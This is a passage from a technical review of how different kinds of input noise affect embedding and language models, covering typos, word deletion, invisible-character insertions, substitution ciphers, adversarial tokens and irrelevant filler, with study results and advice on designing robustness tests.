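In these figures, character noise lowers quality far more than word deletion at the same rate, but much of the difference arises because one rate counts characters and the other counts words. A character rate of 2.1% alters 10% of five-letter words, and by the fitted curves, models then keep 83 to 89% of their quality. They keep 85 to 87% when 10% of the words are deleted. By this rough calculation, a wrong letter in a word lowers an embedding model's quality about as much as deleting the word. That is still a poor result for the models, since a person can usually read a word with one wrong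 letter.

If quality falls exponentially, each new error removes the same proportion of the remaining quality. To test this, Tao and colleagues fitted the curve exp(−(*ke*)^β), which is an ordinary exponential when β is 1. The fitted β was 0.96 for character noise, with a 95% interval that included 1, and 1.18 for word deletion, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.33. An exponent above 1 means that the loss starts slowly and then speeds up, as one would expect if redundancy makes up for the first few missing words. Tao and colleagues take the word-deletion result to mean the reverse, that the first few deleted words do disproportionate damage.

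### Why typos produce different curves for different models

Under word deletion, the nine embedding models followed almost the same curve. Tao and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, to measure how much the models differed. It averaged 2.2% under word deletion and 14.2% under character noise.

Training explains the close agreement. Eight text encoders with different designs and different original training had decay rates from 2.1 to 9.7 under word deletion. All eight then received the same short contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. Afterwards, their decay rates were all between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as for the nine ready-made models. Under character noise, the same training reduced the variation only from 29.7% to 13.0%.

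The remaining differences come largely from the tokenizers. Deleting a word doesn't change the other tokens under any tokenizer, but each tokenizer splits a misspelt word differently, so two models given the same misspelt sentence receive quite different tokens.

Models that share a tokenizer differed less under character noise, with a variation of 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. This supports the explanation weakly at best, because the groups are small and their models may have more in common than a tokenizer. Stronger support comes from a test that kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but gathered them into longer runs, which broke up fewer words. As the runs grew from 1 character to 12, the token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. Token damage can therefore differ twofold between texts with the same share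 of corrupted characters, which is another reason to check whether real errors cluster.

The third result came from CANINE, a model that reads single characters, so it has no larger tokens to break. At a character rate of 10%, it kept 70% of its quality, while three ordinary models with the same training kept 53% on average. If CANINE is otherwise comparable, breaking up tokens accounts for 17 of the 47 points that the ordinary models lost, or a little over a third. The other 30 points must have another cause, probably the missing letters themselves.

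A tester can therefore estimate an embedding model's curve for deleted words from the curves of similar models, but needs to test each model separately for typos. The difference matters most in search. When the team deleted words from the queries in a scientific search task at a 10% rate, the models kept 92 to 97% of their search quality. With typos at a 10% character rate, they kept 56 to 77%.

### Changed predictions are not lost accuracy

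Tao and colleagues tested the 18 language models differently. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the next token after a clean sentence and after its noisy version, using 1,000 sentences from news, encyclopedia articles, film reviews and other sources. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they have nothing in common. They subtracted the divergence from 1 to get what they call retained agreement. These results show how much the noise changed the models' predictions, but not whether the models got more answers wrong.

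The difference between the noise types was smaller here. The variation between models was 2.0% for word deletion and 4.8% for character noise. Dividing each model's divergence by its highest level changed these figures to 5.7% and 7.0%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the measure. Comparing decay rates alone gave a larger gap, 5.3% against 15.2%. Keyboard slips, OCR confusions and swapped letters behaved much like random characters.

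Divergence is a poor guide to accuracy. At a character rate of 10%, Llama-2-7B had the smallest divergence, at 0.24, while Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, two of the largest and most capable models, had the largest, at 0.36. Yet Llama-2-7B is unlikely to be the best of the 18 models at reading damaged text. More capable models may diverge more because they make sharper predictions on clean text, which leaves more room for those predictions to change.

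The same paper also reports accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on clean examples, which it used as a baseline for training on noisy text. The fine-tuned model sorted news stories into four topics with 76% accuracy on clean text, 76% at a character rate of 10% and 61% at 30%. Its accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 91% to 83% and then to 55%, little better than chance. The 10% rate considerably changed the original model's predictions, with a divergence of 0.32, but did not change the fine-tuned model's accuracy on news topics.

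### What token-edit distance leaves out

Token-edit distance predicts harm better than the noise rate does, but it can still be misleading. Tao and colleagues found that, at equal token-edit distances, changing whole words moved an embedding model's vectors about three times as far as changing characters did. Deleting a word removes its meaning, whereas misspelling it leaves most of its letters in place.

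Zhuo and colleagues used the same single-character split as Zheng and colleagues on clean school mathematics problems. At four to five characters per token, this split gives a distance of about four per clean token, several times the roughly 0.7 that random character noise causes at a rate of 10%. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of the problems, compared with 94.1% under the normal split. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%, so the ability to read unfamiliar tokens evidently depends on model size.

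Added words also raise the distance without doing much harm. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 mathematics problems with fillers such as "um", which lengthened the average problem from 59 tokens to 63. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.6%. Keyboard slips lengthened the average problem to only 62 tokens but reduced accuracy to 64.2%. Swapped letters broke up the words about as much as keyboard slips did, but the model still solved 68.2% of the problems. Differences of a few points on 500 problems may be partly due to chance, but a count of changed tokens doesn't measure whether the model can recover what the noise removed.

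### Choosing realistic levels

If the noise is meant to imitate users, its levels should come from records of how users type. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 168,960 volunteers who copied 15 sentences on a computer keyboard. They left 1.17% of characters wrong on average, and nine out of ten left fewer than 2.66% wrong. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) found that 37,370 volunteers typing on phones left an average of 2.3% wrong. If the errors were independent, about 6% of five-letter words typed on a computer and 11% of those typed on a phone would contain an error.

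Both studies measured people copying text, and the computer study excluded anyone with an error rate above 25%. People writing a hurried message may make more errors. Even so, a typo test that alters 10% of characters has more than eight times the average error rate for a computer keyboard, and is closer to a poor scan of an old newspaper.

| Situation | Characters wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
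| Computer keyboard, average | 1.2% | about 6% (calculated) |
| Phone, average | 2.3% | about 11% (calculated) |
| Historical French scans, average | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Historical English scans, average | 9.9% | 25.9% |

Sensible levels for keyboard errors would be 0, 1, 2.5, 5 and 10% of characters. The first few cover normal use, and the last shows how well the model copes with more noise than that. For scans, 2, 5, 10 and 20% would be better. Word deletion can go higher, perhaps to 50%, because quality falls more slowly. The levels should be closer together at the low end, where most real inputs lie and an exponential curve is steepest.

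No single error rate is safe for every purpose. In *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR*, preserving 80% of the parts of speech required a syllable error rate of 7.8% or less, while preserving 80% of the names and other entities required 0.7% or less. A lower rate also doesn't guarantee less harm in a different collection. Piryani and colleagues tested six models on questions about their scanned texts and checked whether each reply contained the correct answer. On the English scans, the models kept 85 to 92% of the score they got on corrected text. On the French scans, which had about half the character error rate, they kept only 78 to 81%. The documents and questions differed too, so this is weak evidence about French itself, but it's a good reason to test on the documents a service will handle.

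Short inputs need extra care because random noise affects them unevenly. If a program deletes each word with probability 0.1, about 43% of eight-word questions stay unchanged (0.9⁸), and a few lose three or more words. A tester can instead fix the number of errors, as Zhao and colleagues did by multiplying the typo rate by the number of words and rounding. With either method, the rate in the finished text can differ from the setting, so the tester should measure and report the actual rate.

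### Reporting a curve

Testing at a single noise level doesn't show how fast performance falls as noise increases, or whether it keeps falling. Zhu and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, simulating keyboard slips by changing one character in some of the words. The models solved 61.9% of the problems on average when 5% of the words were changed, and 19.1% when 30% were changed. Testing only at the lower level would have made the models look fairly robust.

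Performance can recover as noise increases. Tong and colleagues gave models two versions of a long document and asked which lines were missing from one of them. They inserted spaces inside words at eleven rates, from 0% (no spaces) to 100% (a space between every pair of adjacent letters). Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku got worse up to a moderate rate, then partly recovered towards 100%. Grok-4.1-Fast mostly declined. On code, the three models that recovered also improved slightly at first, before their scores fell. Testing only 0, 50 and 100% would miss that initial rise, and testing only 50% could wrongly suggest that heavier noise would be worse.

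Repeated runs also matter, because the same nominal noise rate can produce very different losses. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics three times, each on a different sample of problems, with keyboard slips in 10% of the words. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 51.8% in the main experiment, which used 1,000 problems and three random seeds. It fell from 69.4% to 64.2% in a test with 500 problems, and from 80% to 42% in one with 100. Random sampling can't easily account for losses ranging from 5 to 38 points, so the settings must have differed in some way that the noise rate doesn't capture.

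One possible reason that results differ between studies is how they treat numbers. The mathematics failures that Zhu and colleagues analysed mainly involved damaged numeric tokens, whereas Zhao and colleagues did not alter numbers, whether written as digits or words. Their mathematics results would therefore not be comparable even at the same noise rate. A full description of the amount of noise gives the unit, the number of edits per word, the parts of the text that the program excluded, and the rate it actually produced. The token-edit distance is also useful when the models have different tokenizers.

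The vertical axis of the curve needs a decision too. Retained accuracy is easy to understand, but it flatters models on multiple-choice tests, because a model that has lost the text completely can still guess. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) corrects for this with

*R* = 100 × (noisy score − *c*) ÷ (clean score − *c*),

where *c* is the score from guessing. If accuracy on a four-choice test falls from 80% to 60%, retained accuracy is 75%, but *R* is 100 × 35 ÷ 55, or 64. On a two-choice test the same fall gives an *R* of 33. The study adds 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of questions from the original set many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time.

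Correcting for guessing makes the estimated loss much larger for the four models of Zhu and colleagues. Their average accuracy over all four sets of questions fell from 74% on clean text to just under 40% when 30% of the words had a typo, so they retained about 54% of their accuracy. Guessing would score about 31% on the same mix of questions if the mathematics problems count as zero. *R* is then only about 20, which means the models lost about four fifths of their accuracy above guessing.

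## Varying how regular and predictable the noise is

To measure the effect of regularity, a tester has to compare two texts with the same amount and kind of noise, one patterned and one random. Two results from earlier sections seem to show that patterned noise is milder than random noise, but they involve different kinds of noise. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 88.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when an invisible character followed every character, but only 16.0% when every eligible word contained four typos. Zhuo and colleagues, who ran both tests, suggest that models can learn a fixed pattern of insertions, while typos are too irregular to learn in this way. Typos also destroy letters, which insertions do not, so they would probably do more harm even if they followed a strict rule.

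A tester can make three properties of the noise more or less predictable. Placement is where the noise falls, which may be after every letter or only after some. Content is what the noise consists of, either one symbol throughout or a random choice from many. Mapping applies only to replacements and is whether the same word gets the same replacement every time.

| Property | Patterned | Random |
|---|---|---|
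| Placement | c.a.t.s. | c..at.s. |
| Content | c.a.t.s. | c#a.t%s! |
| Mapping ("the red door and the blue door") | the red lamp and the blue lamp | the red lamp and the blue soup |

Both versions in each row have the same number of added symbols or replaced words, so a difference in accuracy can't come from the noise rate. Ideally the token-edit distance would match too, but that is harder to do.

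### Measuring predictability in bits

Entropy puts a number on how unpredictable the noise is. If a program picks each symbol from a set and picks the *i*-th one with probability *pᵢ*, each symbol carries

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

bits. When *k* symbols are equally likely, this is simply log₂ *k*, so a single repeated symbol carries 0 bits and a random choice from 256 carries 8. The probabilities matter as well as the size of the set. A program that inserts a dot nine times out of ten and a hash otherwise uses two symbols but adds only 0.47 bits each time. Order matters too, because a fixed cycle of dot, hash and percent sign is fully predictable to a reader who has spotted it, although each symbol makes up a third of the noise. The relevant figure is therefore the entropy of each symbol given the ones before it.

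Irregular placement adds entropy beyond that of the inserted symbols. If the program inserts 0, 1 or 2 symbols after each character with equal probability, the count has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The total entropy added per character of the original text is the entropy of the count plus the average count times the entropy of a symbol.

| Noise after each character | Average count | Bits per character |
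|---|---|---|
| One symbol, always the same | 1 | 0 |
| One symbol, from a set of 27 | 1 | 4.75 |
| One symbol, from a set of 256 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 to 2 copies of the same symbol | 1 | 1.58 |
| 0 to 2 symbols, from a set of 256 | 1 | 9.58 |

Every row has the same amount of noise on average, and nearly the same amount in practice. In a problem of 200 characters, drawing a count of 0, 1 or 2 for each character gives an average of 200 symbols, with a standard deviation of about 12. A tester who wants an exact match can distribute exactly 200 symbols at random.

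These bits measure how much unpredictable material the noise adds, but the original text may still be intact. A model that ignored exactly the noise tokens would do equally well in all five rows. Predictability matters only if it helps the model identify which tokens to ignore, and there is some reason to think it does. One repeated symbol appears 200 times in a 200-character problem, while each symbol from a set of 256 appears less than once on average, so the model has little repetition to learn from.

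### One symbol or 256, a fixed count or a varying one

Zhuo and colleagues used variation selectors, a group of 256 Unicode characters that are invisible on the screen. In the main experiment, a program inserted one, two or three of them after every character, including spaces and punctuation, and chose each at random from all 256. The placement was therefore completely regular, but the content was highly unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

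| Model | Mode | Clean | 1 inserted | 2 inserted | 3 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | thinking | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | non-thinking | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | non-thinking | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | non-thinking | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
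| Qwen3-8B | non-thinking | 93.2 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | non-thinking | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With three insertions, noise makes up 75% of the characters, and DeepSeek-Reasoner solved seven problems in ten. Llama-3.1-70B lost nearly all its accuracy with one insertion. It solved 88.3% of the clean problems when each character was a separate token, so broken words were not the main cause. Regular placement evidently helps some models far more than others. Model size only roughly predicts which ones benefit, since Qwen3-14B scored 11.7% with one insertion and the smaller Qwen3-8B did better.

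In this table, the amount of noise changes along with its entropy. To separate the two, Zhuo and colleagues used Qwen3-30B and varied first the size of the symbol set, then the regularity of the count. The first two rows of the table give Qwen3-30B's scores on clean text for comparison.

| Version of the problems | Bits per character | Solved by Qwen3-30B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, normal tokens | 0 | 94.1% |
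| Clean, one token per character | 0 | 91.4% |
| Invisible symbol, always the same | 0 | 67.1% |
| One invisible symbol, from 256 | 8 | 43.4% |
| 0 to 2 invisible symbols, from 256 | 9.58 | 25.8% |

The paper doesn't state how many insertions the 67.1% refers to. The discussion compares it with 2.2% for the full set of 256 symbols, but that is the thinking-mode score for three insertions, and the experiment used the non-thinking mode. Accuracy was much higher with one repeated symbol than with the full set, by 24 percentage points if the 67.1% is for one insertion or by about 64 points if it is for three. In the second case, the score for one insertion was presumably higher than 67.1%. Zhuo and colleagues also tried sets of 4 to 128 symbols and report that larger sets did more harm.

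The last step in the table is the effect of irregular placement. Varying the count lowered accuracy by 18 points, far more than chance would produce on about 1,300 problems. In thinking mode, the score apparently fell from 57.5% to 45.7%. (The discussion swaps the two non-thinking figures and prints 45.7% for both thinking conditions, but the results tables give 57.5% for the fixed count.)

Randomness in where the noise falls seems to do more harm per bit than randomness in which symbols are inserted. Varying the number of insertions added 1.58 bits and lowered the score by about 11 points per bit. Going from one symbol to 256 added 8 bits and lowered the score by 3 points per bit, if the 67.1% is for one insertion. Even if a single repeated symbol did no harm beyond splitting up the words, the drop would be only 6 points per bit. This is likely because every second token is a letter when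 the number of insertions is fixed, whereas the model has to find the letters some other way when the number varies.

But a varying count also changes the tokens. About a third of the characters get no symbol after them, so pairs such as "th" are sometimes adjacent and the tokenizer may join them. The model then receives a mix of single letters and longer fragments, which may account for some of the 18 points. Comparing a fixed count of two with a random count of one, two or three would avoid this, because every letter would still have a symbol after it. Qwen3-30B is the wrong model for that test because it fails nearly every problem at an average of two insertions, so its accuracy has little room to fall if regularity matters. It solved 4.7% of the problems with a fixed count and 5.5% with a random one, a difference well within chance. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which still solved 80% of the problems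 with two insertions, would be a better choice.

Tong and colleagues' experiment with inserted spaces, described in the previous section, also suggests that noise does less harm when its placement is regular. If each gap between letters receives a space with probability *p*, the placement has an entropy of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits per gap. That is 0.47 bits at 10%, a maximum of 1 bit at 50%, and 0 at 100%, when every gap has a space. Three of the four models did worst at a moderate rate and partly recovered towards 100%, as the placement became more regular. The tokens also became more uniform, so this result doesn't separate the effect of placement from that of tokenization either.

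### The same pattern in a longer text

A rule such as "ignore every second character" would work as well on a long text as on a short one. Zhuo and colleagues tested whether models had worked out such a rule by putting a story of roughly 50, 90 or 190 words before each problem and inserting one invisible character after every character of both. The story, about an arcade player who has to answer a question before the staff will turn on the machine, contained nothing useful for the answer.

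| Text given to Qwen3-30B | Clean, non-thinking | Noisy, non-thinking | Clean, thinking | Noisy, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 94.1 | 43.4 | 95.6 | 57.5 |
| With 50-word story | 93.6 | 37.0 | 95.7 | 56.6 |
| With 90-word story | 93.5 | 28.9 | 96.2 | 44.5 |
| With 190-word story | 93.2 | 5.2 | 96.1 | 22.3 |

The clean story did not reduce accuracy. With noise, the longest story reduced non-thinking accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%, although the noise rate, symbol set and placement were the same. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model filters noise implicitly, and less reliably as the text gets longer. They also found that the model's internal representations of clean and noisy text became less similar as the text went on. The model may instead have mistaken parts of the garbled story for the problem. Either way, tests that compare regular and irregular noise should use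 texts of the same length.

The writing system affects the comparison too. Qwen3-30B did much better on the problems in Chinese translation than in English with the same number of symbols inserted per character. This is probably because a Chinese character carries more information than a letter, so fewer symbols are inserted per word.

### When the tokenizer hides the pattern

A pattern that is obvious in the characters may not appear in the tokens. Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after each character, so "the" became "tAhAeA". The placement never varies and the noise has an entropy of 0 bits, so it should have been about as easy to ignore as a single invisible symbol. But Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems. Surprisingly, it did better with two As after each character than with one.

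The tokenizer caused this anomaly. It often merged an inserted A with the letter beside it, so that "tAhAeA" might become "t", "Ah", "Ae" and "A". Which letters merge depends on the tokenizer's stored merges, so the regular string becomes an irregular series of tokens, many of which contain both text and noise. A model can't skip the noise in "Ah" without also skipping the "h". Two As in a row may merge with each other more often, instead of with the text. When Zhuo and colleagues forced the tokenizer to treat every character as a separate token, the anomaly disappeared, even though the characters were the same. This is the clearest evidence that a pattern has to survive tokenization to be useful.

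Asterisks also did more harm than their entropy suggests. Repeated asterisks were about as damaging as invisible symbols drawn from all 256, and far more damaging than one repeated invisible symbol. Merging may again be part of the cause. Asterisks may also be easier to confuse with the text than invisible characters, because they have meanings of their own, such as multiplication in a mathematics problem.

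Testers should therefore judge regularity from the token sequence. Before running the models, they can tokenize the regular and irregular versions of a text and check that each noise symbol has its own token (or the same number of tokens every time) and that the letters split the same way in both. If either check fails, a difference in accuracy may be due more to the tokenizer than to the pattern.

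### The same replacement every time, or a new one

Testing mapping requires replacing tokens, which insertions don't do. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested it with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from solved examples in its prompt. The paper replaced some of the tokens in both the examples and the new question that followed them. The consistent version used a fixed one-to-one table, so "school" might become "apple" wherever it appeared. The inconsistent version replaced each occurrence of "school" with a new random token from the same pool. Both versions left the answers to the examples readable.

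The comparison is well matched because both versions replace the same tokens in the same places and differ only in the mapping. The program swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency, using ten bands based on Wikipedia, and left punctuation unchanged. It also favoured examples containing the tokens it had replaced in the new question, to give the model instances of their use.

The replacement rate here is a share of the model's vocabulary. A few words such as "the" and "of" make up much of any English text, so a rate of 50% could change more than half of a sentence or less than half, depending on whether those words are replaced.

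The four main tasks were judging film reviews (SST-2) and Amazon reviews of beauty products as positive or negative, choosing the most sensible of four continuations (HellaSwag), and deciding which of two nouns or names fits a blank (WinoGrande). The table gives accuracy after 20 examples, first with inconsistent replacement and then with consistent replacement.

| Task and replacement rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
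|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 50% | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon, 60% | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, 30% | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, 10% | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

Consistent replacement gave higher accuracy in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and the average gain over all 16 was 3.3 points. With it, Gemma 2 did slightly worse on HellaSwag and the same on WinoGrande, and OLMo did slightly worse on WinoGrande. Some of these differences are weak evidence because the models scored barely above chance, which is 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on the other tasks. Gains also look proportionally larger when accuracy is measured from chance. On Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14.7 to 22.3 points above chance, an increase of about half.

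The paper's significance tests are somewhat doubtful. They give a p-value that rounds to 0.000 for OLMo's gain of 0.2 points on HellaSwag. With 1,000 questions and three runs, that gain is about six more correct answers out of 3,000, too few for so small a p-value. The results on the two sets of reviews don't depend on these tests, since all eight gaps there are at least 3 points and in the same direction.

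More examples should help a model learn a fixed replacement table but should not help with random replacements. For Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, the gap grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. On SST-2 it grew less steadily, from 2.6 to 6.5. It did not grow on the other tasks, and on HellaSwag it shrank from 2.5 to 0.8. The gap on Amazon reviews also depended on the replacement rate, and was largest when the program replaced 40 to 60% of the vocabulary. At low replacement rates there is little to decode, and above about 70% too little normal text remains to show what the replacements stand for.

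Larger models were no better at using the consistency. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.7% on Amazon reviews with inconsistent replacement and 82.0% with consistent replacement, a smaller gap than the 8B model's. The 70B model scored higher with inconsistent replacement than the 8B model did with consistent replacement, so the ability to use the remaining words mattered more than the pattern. Extra training in following instructions raised the 8B model's scores but left the gaps about the same size overall.

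Fang and colleagues interpret the gaps as evidence that the models learn to decode the replacements. To support this, they read predictions from the model's intermediate layers where a replaced word was about to appear. The later layers gradually came to favour the substitute over the original word when replacement was consistent, but showed no trend when it was inconsistent.

Consistency could, however, help a model even if it doesn't decode the substitutes. If "terrible" always becomes "Senior", a model can learn that reviews with "Senior" are negative without connecting it to "terrible". In HellaSwag, where "piano" became "titled" in both the question and an option, the repeated word links the two regardless of its meaning. Inconsistent replacement removes both clues. The readings from the intermediate layers have the same weakness, because a model tends to predict a word it has already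 seen several times in the prompt, and only the consistent version repeats its substitutes. The experiment shows that consistent replacement does less harm than inconsistent replacement, but not how much of the benefit comes from recovering the original words.

### A perfectly regular code that models can't read

Models can also fail on text altered by a fixed mapping. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim et al., 2026) applied letter-for-letter codes to German, Turkish, French and seven other languages to create languages that no model had seen. Each code swapped vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, using the same table throughout, so the original text can be restored exactly. Models could not undo the codes even with step-by-step instructions. GPT-5.1 scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU when it translated without help. Dictionary entries, sample translations and grammatical notes improved its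 translations into English, but when another model counted the errors, only 11.9% of these translations scored better than the worst possible mark.

Bafna and colleagues give the number of possible codes as the reason. An alphabet of 26 letters has 26! arrangements, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits. But English has about 3.75 bits of redundancy per letter (4.75 minus 1), so about 24 letters should be enough in theory to rule out every wrong code, and somewhat more in practice, because short texts are less predictable. A coded paragraph therefore contains enough information to identify its code, but finding the code can still be hard. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes the general problem as NP-hard for a solver that can only use a language model to score how probable each candidate text is, which means that nobody knows an efficient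 method that always works.

Tokenization probably adds to the difficulty, although Bafna and colleagues do not attribute the difficulty to it. A code that changes "train" to "vsoip" replaces letters according to a simple table, but the tokenizer splits "vsoip" into fragments from its vocabulary, and no equally simple table maps the old tokens to the new ones. Fang and colleagues replaced whole tokens and left part of the text readable, which may be why their models could make some use of the mapping. Testing a letter code with one token per letter would help show whether tokenization matters.

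Models can learn to exploit consistency if their training requires it. The model in *Lexinvariant Language Models* was trained on texts in which every token had a new random identity in each text, so only the pattern of repetitions carried information. As a by-product, it learned to decipher substitution codes from the text in its prompt. Ordinary models are not trained this way, which may explain why they read some random noise better than a regular code. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of mathematics problems in which every eligible word was a random anagram, although no rule restores an anagram with certainty. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it shows that an exact rule for undoing the noise does not guarantee that the damage will be mild.

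### Edits that follow a rule for doing harm

Adversarial noise also follows a rule, but one designed to mislead the model. In their HotFlip experiment, Chan and colleagues put either random tokens or the most damaging tokens from a shortlist in the same positions, so both versions had the same noise rate, unit and placement. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

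| Model | 5%, random | 5%, adversarial | 30%, random | 30%, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

The smallest GPT-2 scored 3.92 on clean text. At a rate of 5%, random tokens raised the score by 0.89 and adversarial ones by 1.46. At 30%, the increases were 4.60 and 7.11. By this measure, adversarial tokens were about one and a half times as damaging as the same number of random ones. The amount of noise mattered more, since 30% random tokens did far more damage than 5% adversarial ones.

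Most of the extra harm came from trying out many candidates. With a shortlist of one token per position, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood at 30% was 8.91, a little above the 8.52 for random tokens. It rose to 11.03 with the standard shortlist of 50 and to 11.65 with 100. A quick version of such an attack that tries few candidates may therefore underestimate the worst case.

Negative log-likelihood favours the attack because HotFlip chooses tokens to maximise it, and part of the increase comes from the improbability of the inserted tokens themselves. The change in the text the models then wrote is a more independent measure, and it shows smaller differences between random and adversarial tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change at a 5% noise rate was 0.18 for random tokens and 0.24 to 0.26 for adversarial ones. At 30%, it was 0.57 to 0.58 for random tokens and 0.61 to 0.64 for adversarial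 ones. Neither measure shows how many more questions a model would get wrong.

The program chose the positions at random, but anyone with the model, the original text and those positions could work out every adversarial token. Given that information, the content of the noise has an entropy of 0 bits, the same as a repeated dot. This doesn't help the model reading the damaged text, because the original tokens are gone and the new ones don't show what they were. Predictability therefore matters for robustness only when the noise can be predicted from the noisy text alone.

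### When a pattern helps

At an equal amount of noise, a pattern helps when the model can use it to tell the noise from the text or to recognise the same word each time it appears. Invisible characters and consistent word replacements both allow this, at least for some models. The benefit was 18 points when the number of invisible characters was fixed and 24 or more when a single symbol was used, but usually under 8 points for consistent word replacements. Repeated insertions leave the original letters in the text, whereas the model has to infer a replaced word's role from other examples.

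The benefit disappears when the tokenizer merges noise with text, as it did with the letter "A", and when the pattern is too complex for the model to work out, as with the letter codes. It also disappears when there is so much noise that the model fails with or without a pattern. Neither the noise rate nor the entropy reveals any of these failures.

A basic matched test uses four versions of each text, in which the number of symbols inserted after each letter is either fixed or varied, and the symbols are either all the same or mixed. All four should contain the same total number of inserted symbols, with at least one after every letter to keep the letters apart. A fifth version, with clean text split into single characters, measures the damage from tokenization alone. A short trial run can find an amount of noise at which the model solves perhaps half to three quarters of the problems in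 the most regular version, so that its score has room to fall in the others.

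## Adding irrelevant text: random filler and readable distractors

Added text leaves every original word intact, unlike the noise in the previous sections, which damages words, replaces them or separates their letters. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long refunds take, and the chatbot's program sends the model the question along with the refund policy, the shipping policy, last week's conversation and a page footer. The input contains the answer without any typos, but it also contains a lot of irrelevant text.

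Such text may lower accuracy because it makes the input longer, because it resembles the question or the evidence (the passage that contains the answer), or because it is coherent and gives the model something else to follow. The shipping policy has all three properties, so any of them could explain a fall in accuracy after adding it. Testers can separate these causes by adding different texts of the same length to the same question.

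| Text added to the refund question | Similar to the question | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | no | no |
| A passage about volcanoes | no | yes |
| The volcano passage with its sentences shuffled | no | only within sentences |
| A passage about exchanging goods | yes | yes |

Comparing a prompt with random words added to one with no added text shows the effect of length. The volcano passage differs from its shuffled version only in coherence, and from the passage about exchanges mainly in similarity.

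### Length on its own

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that longer input lowers a model's accuracy even when the model can find the evidence it needs. They split each test problem into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. To check that models could still find the evidence, they also asked two open models to recite the problems. With essays as filler at the full length, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy on such problems fell by 24.2%.

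Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces, which they considered the least distracting filler. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 30,000 spaces lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.0 points, Gemini 2.0's by 3.9 points and a Claude model's by 67.6 points. The Claude model then scored 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. On school mathematics, Gemini 2.0 scored 6.2 points higher with the spaces than without them.

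A further test masked the filler, so the model could not see it but the question stayed just as far from the evidence. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama still lost 21.1 points on MMLU and Mistral-7B lost 11.8.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking doesn't measure the effect of length. Liu hid a sentence containing a secret code in up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, then asked for the code. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96 to 99% of the time when it could see the filler, but only 48 to 54% when Liu masked the filler. Since the visible filler was just as long, length can't explain the drop. Liu attributes it to the long gap that masking leaves in the numbering of the tokens, because models never encounter such gaps in training.

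Liu also gave the same model MMLU questions with about 4,100 tokens of filler.

| Filler | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

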